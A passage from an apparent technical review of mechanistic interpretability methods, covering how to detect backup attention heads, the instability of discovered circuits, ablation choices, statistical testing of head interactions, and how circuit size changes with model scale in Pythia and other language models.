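The labels also favour the method, since Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the primary heads. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list from the intact model, made up of heads that attend to the right name and would copy it but contribute little to the answer. Three of the five heads on this list were documented backups. The AUC on this list was 0.983 for growth and 0.444 for single ablation.

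Ranking heads in the intact model by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the primary heads gives an AUC of 0.93, almost as good as ranking them by growth. This is consistent with the proof about dormant backups, which covers only information about each component in isolation. If the analyst knows the primary heads, a search of the intact model can find good candidates with little compute.

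### Removing the wrong heads

Removing any important heads might make others look like backups. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the primary set in how much their removal damaged the answer, how much it changed the output, and how deep they were in the network. With these sets removed, the average AUC on new prompts was about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The method therefore responds to which heads are missing, not just to how much their removal disturbs the model.

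Choosing too many primary heads is riskier than choosing too few. With only one of the three primary heads, the AUC was 0.94. Adding one unrelated head to the full set lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

### Freezing the candidates and completing the circuit

A head can become more important after the removal without compensating for it. Gong and colleagues therefore froze the candidate heads at their outputs from the intact model, as they had done with the documented backups. Freezing the eight heads whose importance grew most caused a drop of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for random heads and 0.03 for the heads with the largest effects after the removal.

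A larger loss doesn't mean a better list of backups. Freezing the eight heads that varied most closely with the primary heads caused a loss of 1.97 logits. Freezing the top eight by gradient score caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup. Some of these losses could come from suppressing heads, since holding one at full strength prevents it from weakening. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives another reason to check for suppressing heads. It identifies seven heads on this task whose response follows its proposed law for the strength of an ablation, and all seven push against the answer. It also finds that their opposition is linked to the other heads' output in the intact model.

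Gong and colleagues then tested whether the new heads make the circuit more complete. They kept only the circuit's heads active, removed the primary ones, and compared the fall in logit difference with the fall from removing the same heads in the full model. The gap between the two was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.24 after they added the eight heads with the most growth. Adding random heads instead gave a gap of 0.50. But adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal gave the smallest gap, 0.18, even though only one of those heads was a documented backup. The test also covers only one of the many possible sets of removed heads.

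Another test removed the primary heads along with either the top eight candidates or the documented backups. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 for random candidates. The gap of 0.99 is more than a third of the intact model's logit difference of 2.57, though Gong and colleagues call this a close match.

### Weaker results on other circuits

The method is less convincing elsewhere. Gong and colleagues tested four sets of primary heads with different roles, each on three kinds of prompt, and froze every candidate to measure how much repair it supplied. The rank correlation between growth and repair averaged only +0.12, with +0.20 for the primary name-retrieval heads and +0.03 for heads that detect repeated tokens. So growth poorly predicts how much repair each head provides, even where it identifies the known backups.

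They also tested eight models from other families on repeating random token sequences. They removed the four main heads for this task along with ten more chosen by growth. In every model, this did more damage than removing the four main heads and ten random ones, but so did most of the simpler selection methods. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ratio of damage to that of random selection was 2.9 for growth and 3.8 for single ablation in the intact model. Averaged over families, it was 6.7 for growth and 6.9 for the best gradient score. This test doesn't isolate backups, since removing heads that matter independently also adds to the damage.

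None of the circuits in the study performs arithmetic. The method also can't identify the primary set, so an analyst has to know part of the circuit before starting.

### Redundant heads in a sorting model

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) gives a numerical example of joint removal in much smaller networks. Ye trained four-layer transformers to sort or reverse lists of whole numbers from 1 to 99, then tested them on longer lists. Sorting requires comparing the numbers, while reversing depends only on their positions. Across the 20 components, the rank correlation between gradient size and the effect of ablation was 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting.

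In the sorting networks, gradient scores were too high for heads in the second layer and too low for heads in the last one. Removing one overrated component lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, but removing all of a network's overrated components together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that individual removals predict, but that figure compares the joint removal with the average single removal instead of the sum. Each network had about 3.5 overrated heads, so the sum would be roughly 11 points and the ratio about 4.

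The results also vary between training runs. In one run, removing a single component lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing the components together lowered it by only 14, which suggests no redundancy. In another, single removals had almost no effect, but removing the components together took accuracy from 73% to zero. An answer counts as correct only if the whole list is right, so small effects adding up could explain part of the difference. Ye also used gradients with respect to the weights, so the findings may not carry over to circuit searches, which usually combine gradients with changes in activation.

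### Gradient scores that allow for compensation

Ablating every component of a large model takes a lot of compute. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and identified two reasons why this method misses important components. First, when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, the gradient is close to zero even though a large change would redirect the head. The researchers corrected this by recalculating the attention weights. Second, a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers can nearly cancel, as they do under self-repair. The researchers corrected this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the results.

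These corrections help find a primary component when later layers would compensate for its loss. They don't help much with a dormant backup, which has almost no gradient to correct. The 0.665 in the table above comes from an adapted version of the layer-blocking method. Kramár and colleagues also propose patching random subsets of the low-ranked components to estimate how large an effect the search could have missed. But the estimate assumes that the components' effects roughly add up, so it is least reliable where components back each other up.

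Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found a form of compensation inside a single head. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that contain the same information. Blocking one sends its attention to the other, and the output stays the same. The gradient for the attention score at position $j$ is

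$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_k s_k\,(g_j - g_k),$$

where $s_k$ is the share of attention on position $k$ and $g_k$ is the output's sensitivity to that share. If the two positions are equally useful, $g_j = g_k$ and the gradient is zero. A head that fetches an operand might behave this way when the same number appears twice in the prompt.

Edin and colleagues flatten the attention weights when they calculate the gradient, so that less similar positions also count, and hold the normalisation factors fixed. They tested the method on a benchmark of circuit searches, which scores how much of a model's performance circuits of different sizes recover. For addition and subtraction in Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 1.09, compared with 0.99 for the next best method and 0.25 for random selection. This was the smallest improvement among the tasks tested in that model, and the score doesn't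 show whether any arithmetic heads are backups.

### A proposed test on the heads that carry operands

Llama-3-8B is a good model for a first test on arithmetic because Khan and colleagues have identified heads that carry each operand in A + B + C. Head 16.21 carries A, head 15.13 carries B, and head 15.3 is the main carrier of C, with 15.31 and 16.1 as likely backups. The test described below is only a proposal.

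1. Collect a few hundred sums that the model gets right, and use half for ranking and half for testing. Pair each sum with others that differ in one operand, such as 27 + 15 + 8 and 27 + 15 + 3.
2. For the tests that follow the ranking, measure the logit difference between the two answers, here 50 and 45. This shows whether the model has kept the value of C, and additive effects can't create an interaction in it.
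3. Ablate heads at the last position by substituting their average output over the sums, so that only the values of the operands are lost.
4. Use 15.3 alone as the primary set for C, 16.21 for A and 15.13 for B. Leave 15.31 and 16.1 among the candidates, since the method has to find them.
5. Rank the other 1,023 heads by growth for each operand. One scan of the intact model can serve all three, so the job needs four scans. At the speed that Gong and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B, this would take about 12 minutes with 48 prompts.
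6. Check whether 15.31 and 16.1 rank near the top for C. If they don't, the method has missed the best-documented case of compensation in addition.
7. Repeat the ranking with a different head weakened in place of 15.3. For example, scale down 16.21 until the damage is the same. If 15.31 still rises to the top, its growth isn't specific to the loss of C.
8. Remove 15.3 and freeze the leading candidates at their intact outputs. Freezing 15.31 can't have any effect, because its output doesn't change. A loss from freezing 16.1 would show that this head responds to the removal. Repeating the ranking with fixed normalisation factors would show how much of the growth is rescaling.
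9. Remove 15.3, 15.31 and 16.1 in all seven combinations and calculate the pairwise and three-way interactions. Positive values would confirm that the heads back each other up. Values near zero would mean that the accuracies Khan and colleagues reported reflect separate contributions and a threshold.
10. Remove the same heads on name retrieval and on other prompts without numbers, to see whether the backups are specialised for carrying operands.

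For A and B, a strong backup would be surprising, because removing either main head already destroys most of the model's accuracy. The ranking could still identify partial backups that restore some of the logit difference, but not enough for the model to answer correctly.

MLP neurons could compensate too, but the 16 layers from layer 16 onwards contain about 229,000 of them. Ablating each one twice would take roughly 22 hours at the same speed. It would be much quicker to rank the neurons by growth in a gradient-based score, then ablate only the top few hundred.

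## Telling redundancy from noise

The ranking proposed for Llama-3-8B would put some head at the top even if no head were a backup. A head can look like a backup because of the particular prompts, a mixture of different problems, the unit of measurement, or the value that replaces a missing output, and each of these needs a separate check.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate that depends on the sample used. They find instability at three stages. First, a connection's effect varies from prompt to prompt. When they patched connections one at a time in GPT-2 small on the year task, the standard deviation of an effect across prompts was often about half its mean. Second, attribution patching, the gradient-based shortcut, adds error, and the standard deviation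 then often exceeded the mean. Third, the search averages these scores over a limited set of prompts and applies a cut-off, so a small change in an average can move a connection into or out of the circuit.

To see how much this matters, they used bootstrapping: they drew 100 datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. The table shows the average overlap between pairs of circuits for the year task, measured as the number of shared connections divided by the number found in either circuit.

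| Prompts | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Newly generated | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrased | 0.64 | 0.85 |

The circuits performed about equally well in all six cases, disagreeing with the full model on 17% to 24% of prompts on average. Finding two of them doesn't necessarily mean that the model has two interchangeable ways to compare years, because the circuits are small and may overlap substantially. With one standard setting, the instruction-tuned model's circuit had 16 connections, and two circuits of that size that share eight have an overlap of 8/24, or 0.33. A typical pair may therefore share about half of its connections, and many of the others could be borderline cases.

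Oddly, bootstrapping the old prompts changed the circuits more than generating new ones did. On name retrieval in Llama-3.2-1B, the average error was 66% with bootstrapped prompts and 15% with new ones, so the two tests probably also differed in some other way.

The search settings also affect which circuit is found. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned model. Two of the resulting circuits had errors of 19% and 20% but an overlap of only 0.086, with three shared connections between circuits of 28 and 10. Li and Subramani found that changing the attribution method altered the circuit more than changing the task. Circuits from two methods for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits from one method for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

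Some parts of a circuit are much more stable. Across 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small, found with many different settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared. The connections from MLP 9 to MLP 10 and from MLP 10 to the output appeared in about 90% of the circuits. Hanna and colleagues had identified MLPs 9 and 10 as two of the layers that compare years.

Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Neither Llama model reaches 0.8 on the year task, but some other circuits do. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models represent the difference between living and non-living things, found overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 when it repeated its search with three random seeds and different prompts. A high overlap can be trivial,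 as with GPT-2 small's circuits for subject–verb agreement, which overlapped perfectly but each contained a single connection. How often each connection appears is usually more informative than one average for the whole circuit.

### Common and rare words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied the words in prompts for a single copying task, which involves no numbers. The model reads five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency band in the training data, and a fifth mixed the bands. The researchers extracted 75 circuits, three per condition from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

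Circuits for each band were only 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate on other bands than on their own. Circuits from repeated searches on one band also worked about as well on each other's prompts. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone gave almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. Circuits for the same band did overlap slightly more than circuits for different bands, which could suggest that some connections specialise in rare words, but Bayat Makou and colleagues call this apparent difference "phantom specialization".

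Adding band-specific connections to the core shared by all conditions reportedly helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as the band the connections came from. But in every model the gain equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added connections probably include many that several bands share. Those connections would be expected to help other bands, which makes the result weaker than it looks.

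To test whether the method could have missed a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the circuit search then detected the difference in both structure and function.

The Pythia results don't establish redundancy either, although Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that larger models have more interchangeable routes. They used a greedy search. If many connections each contribute a little, which ones the search keeps can depend on chance, so two runs can keep different connections with the same total contribution. To show that one set can replace the other, researchers would have to remove the two sets from the full model, both separately and together.

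Test results also depend on which connections are left intact. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including ones that the search rejected. In the Pythia models, this raised the shared core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. The extra connections can make the rest of the network look unnecessary even when the core depends on it.

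### One task, several mechanisms

A dataset can also contain problems that the model solves in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, built such a dataset for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by combining addition with entity binding, in which the model has to recall which object is in which box. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's connections. The table shows faithfulness, where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than the model with its circuit components ablated.

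| Circuit found on | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores well on both tasks, but it isn't a shared mechanism. Of its connections, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 28% in both. Without the connections that only addition uses, the model could still solve the entity-binding half of the dataset. The average result would look like partial compensation, even though the model hadn't compensated on any prompt.

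Rai and colleagues then compared variants of a single task, such as sums with two and three operands. Across four tasks and three models, both circuits transferred to the other variant in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Only five of the pairs were arithmetic, all in the Llama model. Both circuits transferred in three of these and one in the other two, so there is little evidence that these variants of addition use entirely different circuits.

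An average interaction can hide differences between prompts. Suppose either of two heads is enough on half of the prompts, and both are needed on the other half. The interaction is +1 on the first half and −1 on the second, so the average is zero, as it would be for two heads that never interact. Researchers can detect these differences by calculating the interaction for each prompt and comparing groups chosen in advance, such as sums with and without a carry.

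When the groups aren't known, Rai and colleagues cluster prompts by which connections matter for each, then search for a circuit in each cluster. The clustering completely separated prompts from different tasks. Within tasks, it was most useful for the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred. Four of these showed a clear division between the clusters' circuits, but random splits of the data also produced a division in two of the seven. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting.

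### Lost margin that accuracy hides

Accuracy doesn't change until the right answer loses its lead over the nearest wrong answer. Suppose five heads each add one logit to that lead, and the rest of the network favours one wrong answer by 1.5 logits. The right answer then leads by 3.5 logits, so removing any three of these heads leaves the model's answer unchanged, even though their contributions only add and no head makes up for the loss of another.

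| Heads removed | Lead (logits) | Probability of right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 97% | 100% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 92% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 82% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 62% | 100% |
| 4 | −0.5 | 38% | 0% |
| 5 | −1.5 | 18% | 0% |

Four of the heads can be split into two pairs. Removing either pair leaves accuracy at 100%, but removing both lowers it to zero, so the interaction is +100 percentage points. Measured in logits, removing either pair causes a drop of 2 and removing both causes a drop of 4, so the interaction is zero.

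In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026), GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on copying a word from a repeated sequence and 0% on small additions. Accuracy can't fall any further on the additions, and on copying it may stay the same even when the probability of the right answer drops a lot. Huang therefore measured the log probability of the right answer, which can still change in both cases.

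Log probability detects damage well, but it is not additive either. In the five-head example, removing either pair alone lowers it by 0.17 and removing both lowers it by 0.94, an interaction of +0.60. Tests for redundancy should use the logit difference, with the same rival answer in every condition.

Averaging percentages can also mislead. Miller and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the name-retrieval circuit in GPT-2 small and got a much higher score by averaging each prompt's percentage than by dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the averages gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%, while the separate percentages are 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. When the full model's difference on a prompt is close to zero, the percentage can reach the tens of thousands.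 The share of damage repaired has the same weakness when an ablation removes almost no direct contribution, so it is safer to average the logits first and divide afterwards.

### The value that replaces a missing output

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that mean ablation keeps a head's average output and zero ablation doesn't, so the two measure different kinds of importance. Zero ablation can therefore make heads look like redundant numerical circuits when they only supply a constant offset. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the offset, and later layers work as long as it is at least 1. Zeroing either head does no harm, but zeroing both breaks the model. The interaction is positive, although neither head carries information about the numbers. Mean-ablating both heads would have no effect.

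The choice matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in grammatical agreement, first replacing their activations with zero and then with their average. The damage from the two methods was almost perfectly correlated in most of the models, including the Llama and Mistral ones, but the correlation was 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, the units' average activations are close to zero, so the two methods are nearly the same. In GPT-2, the averages often aren't close to zero. The choice therefore matters for the evidence on backup heads, most of which comes from GPT-2 small.

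Zero ablation and mean ablation gave similar results for arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads that mattered most for school-level word problems, arithmetic performance fell by about 60% with zero ablation and 55% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads made no clear difference.

Resampling leaves in place whatever the two prompts have in common. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Resampling from another prompt doesn't change the positions, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zeroing it breaks the model. Both results are correct, because zeroing removes everything the connection carries, while resampling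 changes only what differs between the prompts. In the word-frequency study, connections seemed slightly more useful for their own band under resampling, but this advantage was not statistically significant under mean ablation.

An ablation can also remove something other than the intended head. GPT-2 multiplies the combined outputs of a layer's heads by a matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. Huang found existing code that zeroed a slice of the matrix's output, where every slice mixes all the heads. The effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.06 with those of zeroing the heads themselves, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. A simple check is to confirm that the intervention changes only one head's input to the matrix.

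### Several circuits that pass the same tests

More prompts can reduce instability, but they can't help if several circuits satisfy the same criteria, a problem called non-identifiability. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such circuits in GPT-2 by penalising a second search for reusing connections from the first. On name retrieval, it found circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections that both scored 100% when everything else was set to zero. The two share only 96 connections, though that is about twice as many as random sets of those sizes would share.

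They explain this with a theorem that assumes the connections' contributions are roughly additive. Among so many connections, different subsets will have nearly the same total, so the right answer still ranks first as long as it has some margin. This doesn't require any redundancy. In the five-head example, any two heads are enough for the right answer, so there are ten different two-head circuits, some with no heads in common.

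The two large circuits don't seem to be redundant with each other either. Removing the first leaves 93% of the second in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, no better than choosing between the two names at random. Removing the second instead lowers accuracy to the same level. If removing both also leaves accuracy at chance, the interaction is about −54 points, the opposite of redundancy. The search made this result more likely because it rewarded circuits whose removal destroyed performance. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are essential, or connections outside both circuits push the output towards the wrong name.

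Some circuits may also pass by a method that the intact model doesn't use. The study found one with three connections that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through MLP 0 and head 10.7 to the output. In the intact model, head 10.7 attends to the right name and suppresses it. The isolated circuit lacks the inputs that direct the head's attention, so the head probably attends equally to every word. It would then suppress John more than Mary simply because John appears twice. If so, zeroing the rest of the network created a new solution instead of revealing an existing one.

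These connections again look redundant when measured by accuracy. Removing any one of the three from the full model lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 points, while removing any two lowers it by about 69. This is strange because the connections form a chain, so removing one should do about as much damage as removing two. Measuring the logit difference would show whether removing one connection already eliminates most of the margin for the correct answer.

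### The error in an interaction

Even with a good measure, an interaction is harder to estimate than a single effect because it combines four averages. Let $m$ be the average logit difference in each condition. Each drop is the intact model's average minus the average after an ablation, so

$$I = d(ab) - d(a) - d(b) = m(a) + m(b) - m(ab) - m(\text{intact}).$$

Suppose an experimenter uses a separate random sample of $n$ prompts for each condition, and the logit difference has standard deviation $s$ in all four. Each average then has variance $s^2/n$. The variances of independent quantities add up, even when one quantity is subtracted from another, so the standard error of the interaction is

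$$\mathrm{SE}(I) = \sqrt{\frac{4s^2}{n}} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is twice the standard error of one average. With $s = 2$ logits and 100 prompts per condition, each average has a standard error of 0.2 and the interaction has one of 0.4. A true interaction of +0.3 would be lost in the noise.

Using the same prompts in all four conditions helps, because a prompt that is easy for the intact model usually stays relatively easy after an ablation. This shared variation cancels out. If the results for any two conditions have correlation $\rho$ across prompts, the standard error becomes

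$$\mathrm{SE}(I) = \frac{2s\sqrt{1-\rho}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, the error in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.13, as much as it would with ten times as many prompts. The experimenter can calculate the interaction for each prompt and get the error from the spread of those values, without estimating $\rho$.

Prompts built from one template tend to give similar results, so averaging over them reduces noise less than averaging over the same number of independent prompts. With $k$ prompts per template and a correlation of $r$ between interactions within a template, the variance of the average is $1 + (k-1)r$ times as large as it would be with independent prompts. For 15 templates with 20 prompts each and $r = 0.2$, the factor is 4.8, so the average over all 300 prompts is about as precise as an average over 62 independent ones.

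### False positives in a search

Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads. Suppose their true average interactions with some primary head are all zero, although the values vary from prompt to prompt. Testing each head at the 5% level would produce about 51 false positives (1,024 × 0.05). Testing all 523,776 pairs of heads would produce about 26,000 if their true averages were also zero.

The highest-ranked heads also look stronger than they are. If 1,024 heads had no true interaction and each estimate had the standard error of 0.13 from the paired example, the largest estimate would be about +0.4, assuming the errors are independent. The expected estimate for that same head on new prompts would be zero.

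Huang shows how a promising result can weaken with more data. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on copying in GPT-2 small, using 100 prompts, then tested them on another 100. Removing one of them lowered the log probability of the right answer by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers, so the heads did affect copying. To test whether they were specialised, Huang subtracted their effect on addition, leaving a difference of 0.14 with a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run with 500 examples, the difference fell to 0.06 and the p-value rose to 0.27. Addition was also a poor comparison task, because GPT-2 small got none of the sums right.

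### A protocol

These checks can be combined into one procedure for testing whether a component backs up another.

1. Choose the primary components, the rival answers and the groups of prompts before looking at any results.
2. Use one set of prompts to find candidates and another to test them. Keep each template entirely in one set, so that a candidate can't succeed just because it suits a familiar wording.
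3. Repeat the search with control sets in place of the primary components. Match them for damage and depth, as Gong and colleagues did, and use several. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that one random set of heads was representative in OLMo 1B, but that a large effect in Pythia 1B came mostly from the particular set drawn. It recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect.
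4. Run the intact model, both single ablations and the joint ablation on the same prompts, and calculate the interaction in logits for each prompt.
5. Bootstrap by template. Draw whole templates with replacement, keep all of their prompts and recalculate the average interaction each time. The spread of these averages shows the uncertainty. With only a handful of templates, it will be unreliable.
6. Correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by 1,024, which gives about 0.00005. An experimenter who compares each head with 1,000 random controls can't reach that, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. It would take at least 20,479 controls. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the selected heads.
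7. Repeat the test with mean ablation and with several resampled values. An interaction that appears only with zero ablation may reflect the loss of a constant offset.
8. Repeat the whole procedure in models trained separately from different random seeds, and analyse each model on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared 80 pairs of structural and functional measures across their Pythia models. In 47 of them, a correlation in the pooled data disappeared or reversed within individual models.

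Few studies of arithmetic have checked whether a circuit recurs when the same model is trained again. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns that it may not, and compares heads across training runs by their attention patterns. Models suitable for this check exist at very small sizes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) repeated its analysis of attention heads on nine versions of Pythia-14M that differ only in their random seed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token appeared at about the same stage of training in each seed of that model.

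A model with 14 million parameters may not be able to add reliably, so a test of arithmetic backups would probably need repeated training runs at a larger size. The test would also have to match heads across runs by what they do. If Llama-3-8B were retrained, there would be no reason to expect head 15.31 to be a backup for the third operand again, but some other head might do the same job.

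## How circuit size changes with parameter count

Pythia-70M has 48 attention heads and 6 MLP layers. Pythia-2.8B has 40 times as many parameters and about 20 times as many heads and MLP layers combined. A circuit can therefore include more of these components in the larger model while making up a smaller share of the total.

Models with more parameters do not always have more components. Pythia-1B has 128 attention heads, fewer than the 144 in Pythia-160M, because most of its extra parameters go into wider layers. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 384 heads and 24 MLP layers.

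### Circuit size across the Pythia family

In an early systematic study, Tigges and colleagues searched Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for the circuits behind four tasks: the year task, name retrieval, subject–verb agreement and choosing a pronoun of the right gender. They ranked connections by a gradient-based score and looked for the smallest set, up to 5% of all connections, that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They repeated this at many points in training and averaged the number of heads and MLP layers in the circuits.

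Circuit size rose with model size on all four tasks. The correlation was 0.9 for the year task, 0.72 for name retrieval and for subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. But each correlation is based on at most six model sizes. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the correlation for the year task does. The 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.33 to 0.99.

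Even the year-task correlation may arise mostly because larger models have more components. Across these six sizes, the total number of attention heads and MLP layers has a correlation of 0.90 with parameter count, so a circuit that always used the same fraction of components would give the same correlation that Tigges and colleagues found. A correlation also doesn't show how fast the circuits grow, since growth from 10 components to 12 and growth from 10 to 100 could both give 0.9.

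The averages include early stages of training, when the models could not yet do the tasks and the circuits found then mean little. Pythia-70M never learned name retrieval. The other models all ended training with about the same performance on each task, so the extra components in larger models did little to improve performance.

The 80% rule can also require different amounts of the mechanism in different models. Tigges and colleagues measured performance on the year task as a difference in probability. In a simplified case with one right and one wrong answer, if the full model favours the right answer by 4 logits, a circuit needs a lead of about 2.0 logits, or 51% of the full lead, to keep 80% of the probability difference. If the full model's lead is 8 logits, the circuit needs about 2.2, or 27%. A circuit in a more confident model could therefore meet the 80% rule with a smaller part of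 the mechanism.

### Heads that swap roles during training

A circuit can keep its size while its members change. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began copying names after 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, meaning it turned an item such as 11 into the next one, 12. It lost this behaviour near the end of training, just as head 11.0 took it on.

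To see whether the method of name retrieval changed as well, Tigges and colleagues divided it into three steps. For each step, they ablated the heads with the relevant role and compared the effect with that of ablating every component that could influence the step. The heads generally accounted for more than half of the total effect, and for more than 70% in the final step. These shares stayed fairly stable through training, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. There were small differences between sizes. Pythia-160M, unlike the larger models, did not use heads that detect a repeated name directly. Tigges and colleagues did not run this test on the year task.

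Role swapping does not prove that the model had a backup, because head 11.0 may have learned the role during further training, like the spare neurons that took over subtraction in Sager and colleagues' small networks. An experimenter could test this by removing head 5.9 shortly before the swap. If head 11.0 immediately contributed more, it was already a backup.

Circuit membership changed less from one checkpoint to the next in larger models, but this could be partly because replacing one head lowers the overlap less when a circuit has more heads. If one head in a five-head circuit is replaced, the old and new circuits share four of the six heads found in either, an overlap of 0.67. Replacing one head in a 50-head circuit leaves an overlap of 0.96.

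Arithmetic neurons change during training too. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B from the earliest checkpoint at which it was good at arithmetic. At each checkpoint, they compared the neurons that followed simple numerical rules with those in the finished model. The neurons that lasted to the end supplied, on average, 79% of the rule-following neurons' contribution. The others gradually dropped out of the circuit.

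### Why the fraction of connections falls

Bayat Makou and colleagues give more detailed figures for five Pythia models, although their main task was copying a word and involved no numbers. The circuit contained 29% to 32% of the connections in Pythia-70M, depending on how common the words were, but only 2.5% to 3.2% in Pythia-1.4B. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their averages.

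| Model | Possible connections | Share kept | Connections kept | Kept per component in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 7.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,400 | 9.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,500 | 8.7 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 6.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,300 | 5.5 |

Between the smallest and largest models, the number of possible connections rises 61-fold and the number kept rises about 5.5-fold, so the fraction kept falls to an eleventh. Most of this fall results from measuring circuits in connections. A connection joins two components, so the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. If every component kept the same number of connections, doubling the components would halve the fraction kept. The number kept per component (last column) changes much less than the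 fraction.

Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B make a better comparison because they have the same number of possible connections. The larger model's circuit kept about a third fewer of them. But Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a separate pruning threshold for each model, and the one for Pythia-1.4B was 2.5 times as permissive, so the search removed more connections. The Pythia-1.4B circuit also matched its full model less closely, with a KL divergence of 0.50, compared with 0.29 for Pythia-410M.

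Moving the threshold by one such step changed circuit size by a factor of about two to three. With the stricter threshold, the Pythia-1.4B circuit would probably have been larger than the Pythia-410M circuit. Whether circuit size grows or shrinks between these two models therefore depends on how much error the search allows.

### Components behind a single prediction

Counting neurons instead of whole layers gives a much larger pool of components. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) studied twelve models from several families, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text. Each component was one MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head (a single number in the head's output before it goes back to the residual stream). Oskin ranked the components by their direct contribution to the predicted token's logit and counted how many it took to reach 90% of the net total.

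The median count ranged from 31 in OPT-125M to 330 in Mistral 7B, a 10.6-fold difference, while parameter count varied 56-fold. The count did not rise steadily with model size. Four models of about 1 billion parameters had counts ranging from 76 to 208, and Llama-3.2 3B had a lower count than Gemma-3 1B.

The three Qwen2.5 models allow a comparison within one family. Oskin measured circuit size in several ways, and the apparent effect of scale depends on the measure.

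| Median number of components | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying 90% of the net contribution | 71 | 132 | 191 |
| Found by tracing their inputs back through the model | 2,406 | 4,076 | 8,602 |
| Removed, in order of contribution, before the prediction changes | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| Enough to reproduce the prediction | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| All components in the model | 138,000 | 294,000 | 631,000 |

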